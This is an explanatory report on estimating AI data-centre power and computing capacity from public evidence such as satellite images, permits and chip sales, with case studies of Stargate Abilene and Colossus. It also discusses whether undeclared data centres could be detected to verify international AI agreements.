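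Planet Labs restored access in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but the restoration seems to have been temporary or incomplete. A New York Times opinion video from November, summarised in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), describes restrictions across wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where US forces are not officially stationed. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) also reported government requests on 29 November.

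The government says Iran could use the images to target American troops. This concern is reasonable for recent pictures of a base, since aircraft and vehicles move, but less persuasive for a data centre that has stood in the same place for a year. The Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any US satellite company, although such evidence would be hard for journalists to obtain.

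The restrictions affect a region where independent checks on data centres are especially useful. Khazna's revised date for Ajman is December 2026, and the first 200 megawatts of the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi are also due in 2026. Researchers who cannot get recent high-resolution images may have to rely on the companies' own statements about whether they met those dates.

Free European satellite images fill part of the gap. In May 2026 the Washington Post reported that Iranian attacks had damaged at least 228 buildings and pieces of equipment on US bases in the Gulf. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) explains that the newspaper's reporters found 128 images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 images. Analysts could use the same approach to confirm that a new data hall in Abu Dhabi has a roof, but not to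 count the fans on its chillers, and they need that count to estimate the hall's power.

The restrictions could become more formal. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate commercial satellite companies, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). The companies already have a strong reason to accept informal requests, because the US government is their main customer. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply images of the same areas. Researchers could then buy Chinese images of Gulf data centres and check the buildings against Sentinel-2 images, but they would have no free way to check the smaller equipment.

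## How far the sources agree when compared

Every kind of evidence has weaknesses, so analysts trust an estimate more when several kinds support it. Few sites have enough public evidence for a proper comparison. Two that do are OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and Colossus, the first of Elon Musk's data centres in Memphis, Tennessee.

### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

The Abilene campus has eight buildings. Crusoe is the developer, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI collected six estimates of each building's facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147 megawatts, which it judged the most trustworthy and consistent.

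Some of the six estimates start from power figures that companies reported. Others come from Epoch's models, which use the cooling equipment or the number of chips. Epoch also uses the substations and gas turbines visible in images. Its methodology gives only the range of the six results, but much of the evidence is public, so anyone can do similar calculations.

| Evidence | Calculation | Facility power per building |
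|---|---|---|
| Reported IT power of 103 MW per building | 103 MW × peak PUE of 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Reported 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips per building | 50,000 × 1.2 kW × 2.44 for everything else on site | 146 MW |
| Substations of 200 MW and 1,000 MW | 1,200 MW ÷ 8 buildings | 150 MW |
| Ten gas turbines of 36.8 MW | 368 MW ÷ 2 buildings | 184 MW |

The power and substation figures are in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the chip count is in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and the turbine rating is in Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale*. An estimate based on cooling would start with the air-cooled chillers beside each building, which have 24 fans each.

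The turbine estimate depends on which buildings the turbines serve. Epoch cites an air permit application for the first two buildings, and the power plant stands next to them. Dividing the turbines' capacity between those two gives 184 megawatts per building, near the top of Epoch's range, which is plausible for a plant with spare turbines. Dividing it among all eight would give only 46. The Texas Tribune reports that the developers have also built 62 diesel generators and want to add 41 more turbines. Adding those turbines to the ten on site would mix planned equipment with built equipment, and some of the equipment may be for a neighbouring expansion that Microsoft will use.

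The closest match in the table, between 144 and 146 megawatts, is the least informative because Crusoe supplied both the power figure and the chip count, and its engineers presumably calculated one from the other. Both calculations also assume the same peak PUE. The substations are a better check because their capacity doesn't depend on that assumption, although utilities and developers usually include some spare capacity.

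On 10 September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, "representing 618 megawatts", which also matches the design figure of 103 megawatts per building exactly. Oracle may have been repeating the design figure it got from Crusoe, so the match adds little to the evidence about power. Oracle's statement is much better evidence that six buildings were ready to use, because Oracle owns the chips and was reporting to its shareholders.

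The 103-megawatt figure is somewhat uncertain because it depends on which chips are installed. Epoch thinks the site contains both B200s and the newer B300s, which draw more power. A building with 50,000 B300s would need about 113 megawatts of IT power, a tenth more than Epoch lists.

The sources agree less well on when the buildings started running. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in an image from 24 March 2026, and Epoch AI had expected them to be running by 1 April. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, which matched only the first two buildings. Epoch then moved its expected date for buildings 3 and 4 to late May, and for the last two from July to November.

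Epoch now lists all 824 megawatts of IT power as operating, but the last 206 are a forecast. Building 8 looked roughly the same in March as Building 3 had the previous September. At the time, Epoch thought Building 3 had started up in April, seven months after the September image, so it forecast that Building 8 would start up seven months after its March image, at the start of November. Epoch has since changed Building 3's date to 23 May, nearly eight months after the September image, so the same reasoning would now put Building 8 in late November.

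### Two meanings of 300 megawatts at Colossus

Several of the published figures for Colossus measure different things, although they seem to agree. On 5 May 2025 the Memphis utility, MLGW (2025), said it was supplying the site with 150 megawatts, 8 through an existing substation and 142 through a new one. Musk's company xAI had asked for another 150 megawatts, which still needed approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power supplier.

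The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch estimated Colossus 1's capacity at about 200 to 500 megawatts from its cooling equipment, and says this is consistent with the published figure of 300. When Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site in May 2026, it said the site had more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists 300 megawatts from the grid and about 198 megawatts of on-site generation.

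| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 150 MW | Grid power supplied in May 2025 |
| 300 MW | Grid power supplied or requested in May 2025 |
| 200–500 MW | Facility power, estimated from cooling equipment |
| More than 300 MW | Probably IT power, stated by Anthropic in May 2026 |
| 340 MW | IT power, estimated by Epoch AI |
| About 498 MW | Grid power plus on-site generation |

The utility's 300 megawatts is a limit on what the site can take from the grid, while Anthropic's figure is probably the power available to the computers. If Epoch's 340 megawatts of IT power is right, the whole facility needs about 410 to 480 megawatts at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. That fits the 498 megawatts of total supply quite well but is far more than the 300-megawatt grid limit.

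The published 300 megawatts falls within the range of the cooling estimate, but this gives the estimate only limited support. The top of the range is two and a half times the bottom, so almost any plausible figure would have fallen within it. The true facility power is probably near the top of the range.

The Federation of American Scientists also estimated that a new substation could supply about 150 megawatts because it looked as large as another that the utility had labelled as 150 megawatts. The utility's later statement supported this. Analysts can therefore use images to apply a known capacity to similar equipment nearby, but this estimate depended on the utility having published the first figure.

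Comparing grid power with chips also shows that Colossus needed another source of electricity. Epoch's timeline lists 200,000 GPUs there in May 2025, with 278 megawatts of IT power. At full load the facility would have needed about 330 to 390 megawatts, while the grid was supplying 150. On-site gas turbines made up much of the difference.

### The turbine count

xAI had asked Shelby County, which includes Memphis, for an air permit covering 15 gas turbines. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group representing opponents of the project, arranged for an aircraft to photograph the site. The photographs showed 35 turbines, according to the group's press release, *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025). Anyone who had relied on the permit application would have missed 20 of them.

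The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* recounts that the group then commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera, and the images showed more than 30 turbines operating. The group was a party to the dispute, but running turbines are among the easier things to identify in a thermal image because their exhaust is very hot. The images show only that the turbines were on during the flight, not how much power they produced over the year.

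The Southern Environmental Law Center and county officials disagreed about whether xAI's turbines had needed permits. The Center argued that xAI was violating the Clean Air Act. County officials maintained that temporary turbines did not need a permit, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. Tri-State Defender reports that more than 30 turbines had run under a provision lasting 364 days.

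On 2 July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines. Two weeks later the law center appealed on behalf of the civil-rights organisation NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green. The appeal challenged both the permit and the department's decisions about the turbines without permits (NAACP, 2025). The county's Air Pollution Control Board dismissed the appeal by 6 votes to 1 on 15 December, which left the permit in force.

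A month later the federal Environmental Protection Agency weakened the county's argument about the temporary turbines. According to the NAACP, the agency said it had historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources of pollution, which need permits, rather than as "nonroad engines". This supports the opponents' reading of the law, but it is not a court ruling that xAI broke the law. xAI told the television station WREG that it had complied with all laws, had taken the temporary turbines out of service and was running only the permitted ones.

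The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from 19 October 2025, which is three fewer than the permit allowed and consistent with xAI's account. A separate dispute continues over 41 turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi.

### When agreement counts as confirmation

Two estimates confirm each other only if one could be wrong without the other being wrong in the same way. Two newspapers reporting the same press release count as one source for the capacity it announces, and two models that share an assumption count as one source for anything that depends on it.

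Suppose several methods each estimate the power of a 100-megawatt site and typically miss by 20 megawatts. If their errors are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so averaging them cancels part of the error. If the errors are related, much less cancels. The typical error of the average is:

typical error of one estimate × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of estimates and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

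| Number of estimates | Error if unrelated (r = 0) | Error if closely related (r = 0.8) | Error if identical (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 MW | 20 MW | 20 MW |
| 2 | 14 MW | 19 MW | 20 MW |
| 4 | 10 MW | 18 MW | 20 MW |
| 16 | 5 MW | 18 MW | 20 MW |

Two unrelated estimates are more useful than sixteen closely related ones. The related estimates may look more convincing, though, because they tend to be close together even when they are all wrong. For example, if four analysts each multiply the correct IT power by a peak PUE of 1.4 at a site where the true ratio is 1.2, they will all get the same facility power, which will be 17% too high.

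At Abilene, capacity estimates based on the chillers, substations and turbines are fairly good checks on one another, because a mistake in counting fans would not affect the rating of a transformer. But engineers sized all of this equipment for the same planned load, so the three estimates would still be about the same if Oracle had filled only half the racks.

Epoch's own methods also overlap. It adjusted its cooling model to fit reference values, some of which came from chip counts. At the sites where they did, any agreement between the cooling and chip models is partly a result of that fitting. Epoch also uses data on who owns which chips to infer what is inside a building, yet its figures for xAI's chips come from its study of xAI's buildings. Epoch says it avoids circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of the ownership data.

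A source that repeats another's figure can still add evidence if it had a reason to check that figure. Musk's posts put the total at Colossus at about 230,000 GPUs, and Anthropic's announcement put it at over 220,000. Anthropic may have got its number from Musk's company, but it was paying for the chips and would soon run software on them. Its statement is therefore stronger evidence than another newspaper article quoting Musk.

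### The 46% that Epoch has located

Chip sales provide a check on worldwide site estimates. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the data centres in its database hold 46% of the AI computing capacity in operation, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. In November 2025 it put the share at about 15%, or 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered.

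On 31 March 2026, Epoch AI had located sites operating 5.2 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold 20.2 million by the end of 2025, and Epoch assumed that chips take three months to start work, so it had located an estimated 26% of the capacity in operation.

The assumed delay affects the share because sales are growing fast. If chips took six months to start running, only the roughly 16 million sold by the end of September 2025 would have been running in March, which would raise the share to 32%. Part of the rise since November 2025 comes from a change in the calculation, because the earlier 15% compared Epoch's sites with all chips delivered, including those not yet running. About a fifth of the chips sold were not yet running at the end of 2025, so the newer method might have given about 19% instead of 15%.

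The width of the 90% interval, 30–79%, suggests that Epoch's errors at different sites are related. For most sites, Epoch expects its estimate of computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth 80% of the time. If 99 sites of equal size had unrelated errors of that size, the errors would mostly cancel and the interval would be only about 44–48%. Some sites are much larger than others, which would widen the interval, but to far less than 30–79%. Most of the uncertainty must therefore come from errors that affect many sites at once, such as a wrong assumption about chip types, or from the sales total and the delay.

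The increase comes mainly from Epoch studying more sites. The database had 13 sites in November 2025, all in the United States, and 86 by 16 September 2026, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44%. The latest version has 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI. It also raises the figure for Colossus 2 from 946 to 1,246 megawatts, making it the largest site by power as well as by computing capacity. Coverage rose by only two percentage points between September and December because the world's stock of chips was also growing.

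A long list of sites can still cover a small share of the world's capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled data on more than 500 systems, largely from public reports, and estimated that they held 10–20% of the world's capacity, based on a similar comparison with chip production and sales. Epoch's first 13 sites covered about as much because each was so large.

Most of the capacity missing from Epoch AI's database is probably at sites Epoch has not examined, rather than at hidden ones. Epoch generally includes a site only if it will have at least about 100 megawatts of IT power when complete, although the threshold is lower outside the United States. It also concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later. It would therefore usually leave out an ordinary hall that a cloud company filled with GPUs in 2023, even if the company listed the address on its website.

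Smaller sites alone could account for much of the unlocated capacity. A 50-megawatt data centre full of B200s would hold about 60,000 H100-equivalents, so a hundred of them would hold 6 million, more than Epoch had located worldwide by March 2026. Chip sales also suggest that the owners are ordinary, since named companies hold most of the world's stock of AI chips.

The coverage figure still can't rule out a large secret site. A classified data centre would be in the missing 54%, along with ordinary ones that Epoch has not yet studied, and the calculation does not distinguish between them.

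## Whether an undeclared data centre could be found

Most of the methods described so far start from a known site, where an analyst can count the chillers, look up the permits and wait for a better image. An undeclared data centre is one that its owner has not reported to the public or to the authority that asks. To find one, an analyst must first decide where to look and then distinguish the data centre from other large buildings. A method that measures a known site well may therefore be little help in a search.

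Many undeclared sites are not hidden. Most of the companies that Texas surveyed about water and energy did not reply, but a state agency could find many of their data centres by asking the utilities that serve them. A site is harder to find if its owner wants to keep it secret, especially if the owner is a government.

### How analysts find sites now

Epoch AI finds most of its sites through company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases. It usually turns to images once it has a rough location. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts looked through images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because these matched the ones at an Amazon site in Indiana.

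Epoch's analysts have also found Amazon and Microsoft data centres by accident, while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park. In both cases they were searching a small area for a familiar kind of building.

Searching without a lead is much more expensive. At $15 per square kilometre, the bottom of the price range for commercial images, one set of detailed images would cost about $41,000 for an average Texas county and $10 million for the whole state. The buyer would also need new images regularly to catch later construction. Free Sentinel-2 images cover the same area, but a 2,000-square-metre building fills only about 20 pixels, too few to show its cooling equipment.

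A searcher also needs to know which data centres are already public. The Federation of American Scientists says no complete public list exists. One commercial database covers more than 13,000 facilities worldwide, including cryptocurrency mines, according to a Princeton University library guide by Bordelon (2026). A building that looks like a data centre but is missing from such a database is worth investigating, although the database may be incomplete.

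### Clymer's image classifier

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published *Data Center Classifier*, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the two smallest was a university's computing cluster.

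Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the classifier recognised, and a perfect score on only a few would be weak evidence that it rarely misses one. If a classifier misses a share *m* of sites, its chance of recognising all *n* sites in a test is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With 10 sites, a classifier that misses a quarter of sites on average would get a perfect score about 6% of the time. The classifier would have to recognise around 100 sites without a miss to make a miss rate above 3% unlikely.

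The four misses are weak evidence too, because a classifier that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample contains no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the results would fit a detection threshold of 4 megawatts just as well as one of 10.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis, but they argue that a single study is enough to show that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. This is reasonable for recognising a data centre in a picture, but a search also needs a low rate of false positives (ordinary buildings wrongly flagged as data centres), and they give no figure for that. A classifier can be tested only on buildings that somebody has already identified, so the sample probably contained few or no sites that their owners had tried to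 hide.

The Federation of American Scientists limited its study of satellite images to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller data centres may be in existing buildings or city centres and lack clear visual signs.

### How the signs fade at smaller sites

Differences in cooling equipment make a threshold near 10 megawatts plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes of site, assuming roughly 1 megawatt per 1,000 H100-equivalents.

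| Computing capacity | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Commercial buildings of all kinds |

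At the largest of these sizes, the cooling equipment looks out of place because the computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, while large cooling towers normally serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider sites of this size "mostly detectable" if nobody is trying to hide them.

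A cooling tower alone is not enough to identify a data centre, because about 3% of the roughly 6 million commercial buildings in the United States have one, or about 180,000 buildings. An analyst would have to distinguish the tall rows of towers on the ground at a data centre from the smaller units on the roofs of other buildings. Looking for cooling towers would also miss Amazon's standard buildings, because they have no obvious fans outside.

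The chillers at a data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents look like those on an ordinary commercial building. A data centre with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43% of US commercial buildings. A sharper image would not help much, because the equipment is similar.

Electricity use is another clue, because a data centre's demand is high and fairly constant, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. The EIA has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

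A constant load of 10 megawatts is large enough for a utility to notice, and until recently relatively few data centres were that large. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated with 70% confidence that there were between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. That was probably an undercount even then, because their data lacked many Chinese sites and companies' private data centres. It is also out of date after three years of rapid construction. Pilz and Heim estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres were above 0.1 megawatts. Data centres near that size also have a power demand similar to that of many ordinary businesses.

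A thermal image could show that a site was busy without showing that it contained AI chips. The warm equipment in SatVu's image of the Rockdale bitcoin mine is of kinds that AI data centres also have.

### Why a search produces so many false alarms

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose a country has a million buildings large enough to check, and 50 of them are undeclared data centres. A classifier that recognised all 50 but wrongly flagged 1% of the other buildings would produce a list of about 10,050, of which only about one in 200 would be an undeclared data centre.

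For half the flagged buildings to be real targets, the classifier could wrongly flag at most one ordinary building in 20,000. Checking the flagged buildings against other evidence, such as electricity records or building permits, is more practical. The table assumes that each extra check keeps 90% of the remaining targets and 1% of the ordinary buildings, and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the earlier checks.

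| Checks applied | Targets still on the list | Ordinary buildings still on the list | Share that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Images and one other check | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Images and two other checks | About 40 | 1 | 98% |

The extra checks make the list manageable, but they also cause the search to miss about ten data centres (false negatives). A researcher estimating national capacity could allow for these, but a government that feared a single secret project could not, because that project might be one of the ten.

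Real checks are also less independent than those in the table. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and power records as independent, but they list hospitals, hotels and supermarkets as lookalikes in both. If a fifth of the ordinary buildings flagged for their cooling equipment also had a constant load, 2,000 of them would pass the second check instead of 100. About 2% of the buildings that passed would then be targets.

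A searcher can reduce false alarms by starting with fewer buildings. If news reports or land purchases narrowed the search to one county with 4,000 large buildings, the same classifier would wrongly flag only about 40. Epoch's method of reading first and looking at images afterwards works so well because the reading narrows the search, so it works less well for a site with no written record.

### The case that a large secret project would be found

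Whether a hidden data centre could be found matters most to people who want governments to agree on limits to AI development. A country might refuse to sign if it thought a rival could break the agreement in secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed proposals for such an agreement. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants to halt work on AI much smarter than humans.

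A proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would require every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Governments would locate sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Finding the rest would take up to two years.

Scher and colleagues are optimistic about finding large sites because these depend on outside power and suppliers. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city and needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in free satellite images. Chip makers and server companies have sales records, and even a classified programme probably bought its chips through a traceable supplier at some stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes a similar point about suppliers of the many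 other specialised components data centres need, and recommends combining this information with inspections of suspect sites.

A data centre needs builders, cooling technicians, equipment vendors, operators and researchers, and any of them might also reveal its existence. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign governments for sites of every size, but satellite images as very useful only for sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more.

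Larger projects are probably harder to keep secret because more people know about them. Suppose each person who knows about a site has a 1-in-500 chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reveals it that year is about 10% with 50 people and 63% with 500. The 1-in-500 figure is invented, and a government could reduce the risk by choosing its staff carefully.

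Rewards could encourage more people to come forward. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, cite a US programme that pays people who report securities fraud 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million for their part in a case that the bank Merrill Lynch settled in 2016. But American law protected them, and the bank could not stop them from contacting the authorities. An employee of a secret state project might have neither advantage. Wasil and colleagues partly recognise this when they suggest regular interviews with staff.

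The timetable in the proposed agreement also depends heavily on cooperation. Owners would have to declare their chips, manufacturers would have to hand over sales records, and inspectors would need access to buildings. Governments with these powers could plausibly find nearly all the large commercial sites quickly. But the timetable is a much weaker guide to how soon one government could find a site that another was hiding.

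### The case that a state could hide one

Aaron Scher was also the lead author of an earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), in which he and Thiergart were more doubtful that secret data centres could be found. They thought a government that already had 5,000 AI chips could probably hide a site containing them. They recommended tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

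Scher and Thiergart's main concern was that several smaller sites can work together. Google had already trained its Gemini models across more than one data centre. If 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each could train a model together, they would have the computing capacity of a 100,000-chip site, but each would need only about 6 megawatts, the amount used by 5,500 US homes. Scher and Thiergart suggested that a government determined to break an agreement could afford this arrangement even if it cost 30% more.

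Splitting a project across twenty sites would make it harder to recognise in images, but it would still need at least as many chips. It would probably also need more buildings, network links and staff, which would give suppliers and whistleblowers more to report. Spreading out a project therefore weakens evidence from images much more than evidence from people and sales records. This supports Scher and Thiergart's advice to concentrate on the chips.

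The smallest site worth finding depends on how much computing a forbidden project needs. The 2025 proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set their limits at 10²⁷. The time a site needs to reach a limit is:

time = limit ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × operations per second per chip)

Scher and colleagues' figures imply a rate of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100-equivalent, which is half its peak speed. The table uses that rate for both limits.

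| Computing capacity | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 4 months | 320 years |

With a limit of 10²⁷ operations, a searcher could concentrate on sites of at least tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, which images can often reveal. A site that looks like an ordinary commercial building could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ in 12 days. Better training methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments would have to lower any limit over time. They conclude that finding hidden sites would become unworkable before the other parts of an agreement did.

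More efficient chips also make an undeclared data centre harder to find. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, computing capacity that needs 10 megawatts today would need only 2.4 megawatts in three years, less than the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed. OpenAI's computing capacity per megawatt grew more slowly, by about 30% a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, the same capacity would need 4.5 megawatts in three years. In either case, the smallest capacity that a search can detect, measured in H100-equivalents, will rise unless search methods improve.

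Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. The number of chips missing from sales records sets only a loose upper limit, on the order of a million. They also warn that their range is very uncertain because researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment.

An undeclared data centre may be easier to find while it is being built. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found this for underwater sites, an unusual type, though some risk of missing the site remains. Regular monitoring that starts before construction is therefore more useful than one thorough search afterwards.

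The reports disagree less than their titles suggest. Both of Scher's reports treat a single site with 100,000 chips as probably detectable, and both recommend combining several methods. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* also concludes that, even under pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The reports disagree mainly about smaller sites run by an uncooperative government, and there is little public evidence to settle that question.

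### What the public and intelligence agencies can each do

Journalists and researchers have found many large commercial sites, including some whose owners wanted less attention, by buying images, reading permits, talking to local people and comparing company accounts. They are much less likely to find a government site in a country without public permits or a free press, because they would have few leads to narrow the search.

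Intelligence agencies can use the same sources and several others. Wasil and colleagues list methods a government can use without the suspected country's permission, including satellite surveillance, informants, customs data and financial records. Scher and Thiergart add intercepting communications and tracking experts' whereabouts. They estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the most advanced AI development, chip design or chip manufacturing, so the unexplained absence of several could be a useful lead.

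Some specialised methods can confirm a suspected site but are no use for searching a wide area. Sensors can pick up vibrations, noise and electromagnetic signals from computing and cooling equipment, but only from nearby. Intercepted internet traffic may also reveal little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the data centre's internal network.

Outsiders can sometimes do nuclear monitoring that was once reserved for governments. Wasil and colleagues note that the Open Nuclear Network, a private group, used commercial satellite images to identify new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. The site's location was already public, so the example supports using images to check a suspected data centre more than searching a whole country for one.

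Nobody outside the agencies knows how well their methods work together, which makes it hard to interpret a search that finds nothing. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a large secret data centre. If a search would find such a site 90% of the time, finding nothing should reduce that estimate to about 2%. If the search would succeed only half the time, the estimate should fall only to about 11%. Clymer's test cannot show which success rate is closer to the truth for a site that a government has hidden.

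## What a facility is used for, and what inspection could add

A search can find a data centre without revealing what it is used for, since the building looks the same whatever its chips are running. Its use can also change without any building work. For example, xAI built Colossus 1 for its own models, but Anthropic later agreed to rent the whole site.

### Owners and tenants

The developer, the chip owner and the user can be three different companies, as at Abilene, and Epoch AI sometimes can't identify the user.

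Knowing who owns a site's chips may not establish who uses them. For Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI lists Google as the owner of the chips and "Google DeepMind (speculative)" as the user. That caution is sensible because Google also rents chips to other companies and runs AI in its own products. Epoch AI doesn't know how Google divides its chips among these uses, so it gives wide ranges for DeepMind's total computing. It has the same problem with Meta. Google also rents some capacity from SpaceX, so it doesn't own all the computing it uses.

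Government work can be harder still to see, because a cloud company can serve an agency from one hall of an otherwise commercial campus.

### Clues from outside, from strongest to weakest

Contract and budget records are the best public evidence of use, because they can name the customer, the place and sometimes the work. For example, the Pentagon openly asked Congress in its construction budgets for money for a "High Performance Computing Center" at Fort Meade, the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA). Many records are less helpful. In 2021 the public learned of an NSA cloud contract worth up to $10 billion only because Microsoft protested the award to Amazon, and the protest revealed the customer and the supplier but no address.

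A cloud region is a group of data centres that a cloud company sells as one location, and the US government accredits some regions to hold secret or top-secret data. When Amazon opened its second top-secret region in 2021, it gave the location only as the western United States, more than 1,000 miles from the first. Accreditation is strong evidence that a company does classified work somewhere, but little evidence of which buildings or how many chips are involved. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had deployed OpenAI's GPT-4 model for US intelligence agencies in a cloud cut off from the internet. Bloomberg reported that the work included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa, a change that overhead imagery could not have shown.

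Job advertisements can narrow down where classified data is handled. Amazon advertises for data-centre technicians in Northern Virginia who already hold a top-secret clearance, which suggests that some halls there handle such data. The advertisements can't show how much of a campus those technicians look after.

Network links would rank higher as evidence if outsiders could see them more often. In 2006 Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, disclosed that the company had copied internet traffic at a San Francisco building and sent it to a secret room for the NSA. The connection was strong evidence of the room's purpose, but an insider had to reveal it. Companies sometimes announce links themselves. Microsoft has said that a dedicated network joins its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they can train models together.

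A lease on military or Energy Department land does not by itself show that a data centre is used for government work. In October 2025 the US Air Force offered to lease land at five bases to companies that wanted to build AI data centres. The tenants' customers could be entirely commercial, as could those of the campuses planned on Energy Department land at Paducah and Savannah River.

Visible security is the weakest clue to what a facility is used for, because commercial data centres have fences, cameras and guards too. A classified site may also be designed to look ordinary, as one planned in Michigan will be.

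### The planned centre near Ypsilanti

The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, plan a $1.25 billion computing centre in Ypsilanti Township. *U-M approves $1.25B supercomputing research center despite community pushback* (Nissen, 2026) reports that the laboratory will be a tenant. The project has an unusually full public record for a facility that would host classified work.

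The stated purpose of the Michigan facility has become more specific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *University of Michigan, Lab to jointly develop Michigan-based AI research center* (December 2024) described research in "science, energy and national security". The University of Michigan now describes a federal building of 240,000 square feet, "including classified research", and about 50,000 square feet for unclassified academic work. The federal research will include "nuclear stewardship", which means using computer models instead of test explosions to check that ageing warheads remain safe and reliable.

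Officials were blunter in person. At an open house in January 2026, Patrick Fitch, a deputy director of the laboratory, said that nuclear weapons research would be a big part of the mission, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Proposed UMich data center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (2026). The research would include work on plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. Michigan News Source reports that one of the two planned computers would process "secret restricted data". Steve Ceccio, who leads the project for the university, said the primary purpose was to continue the laboratory's classified work, according to Epperson's *U-M’s proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization* (2026).

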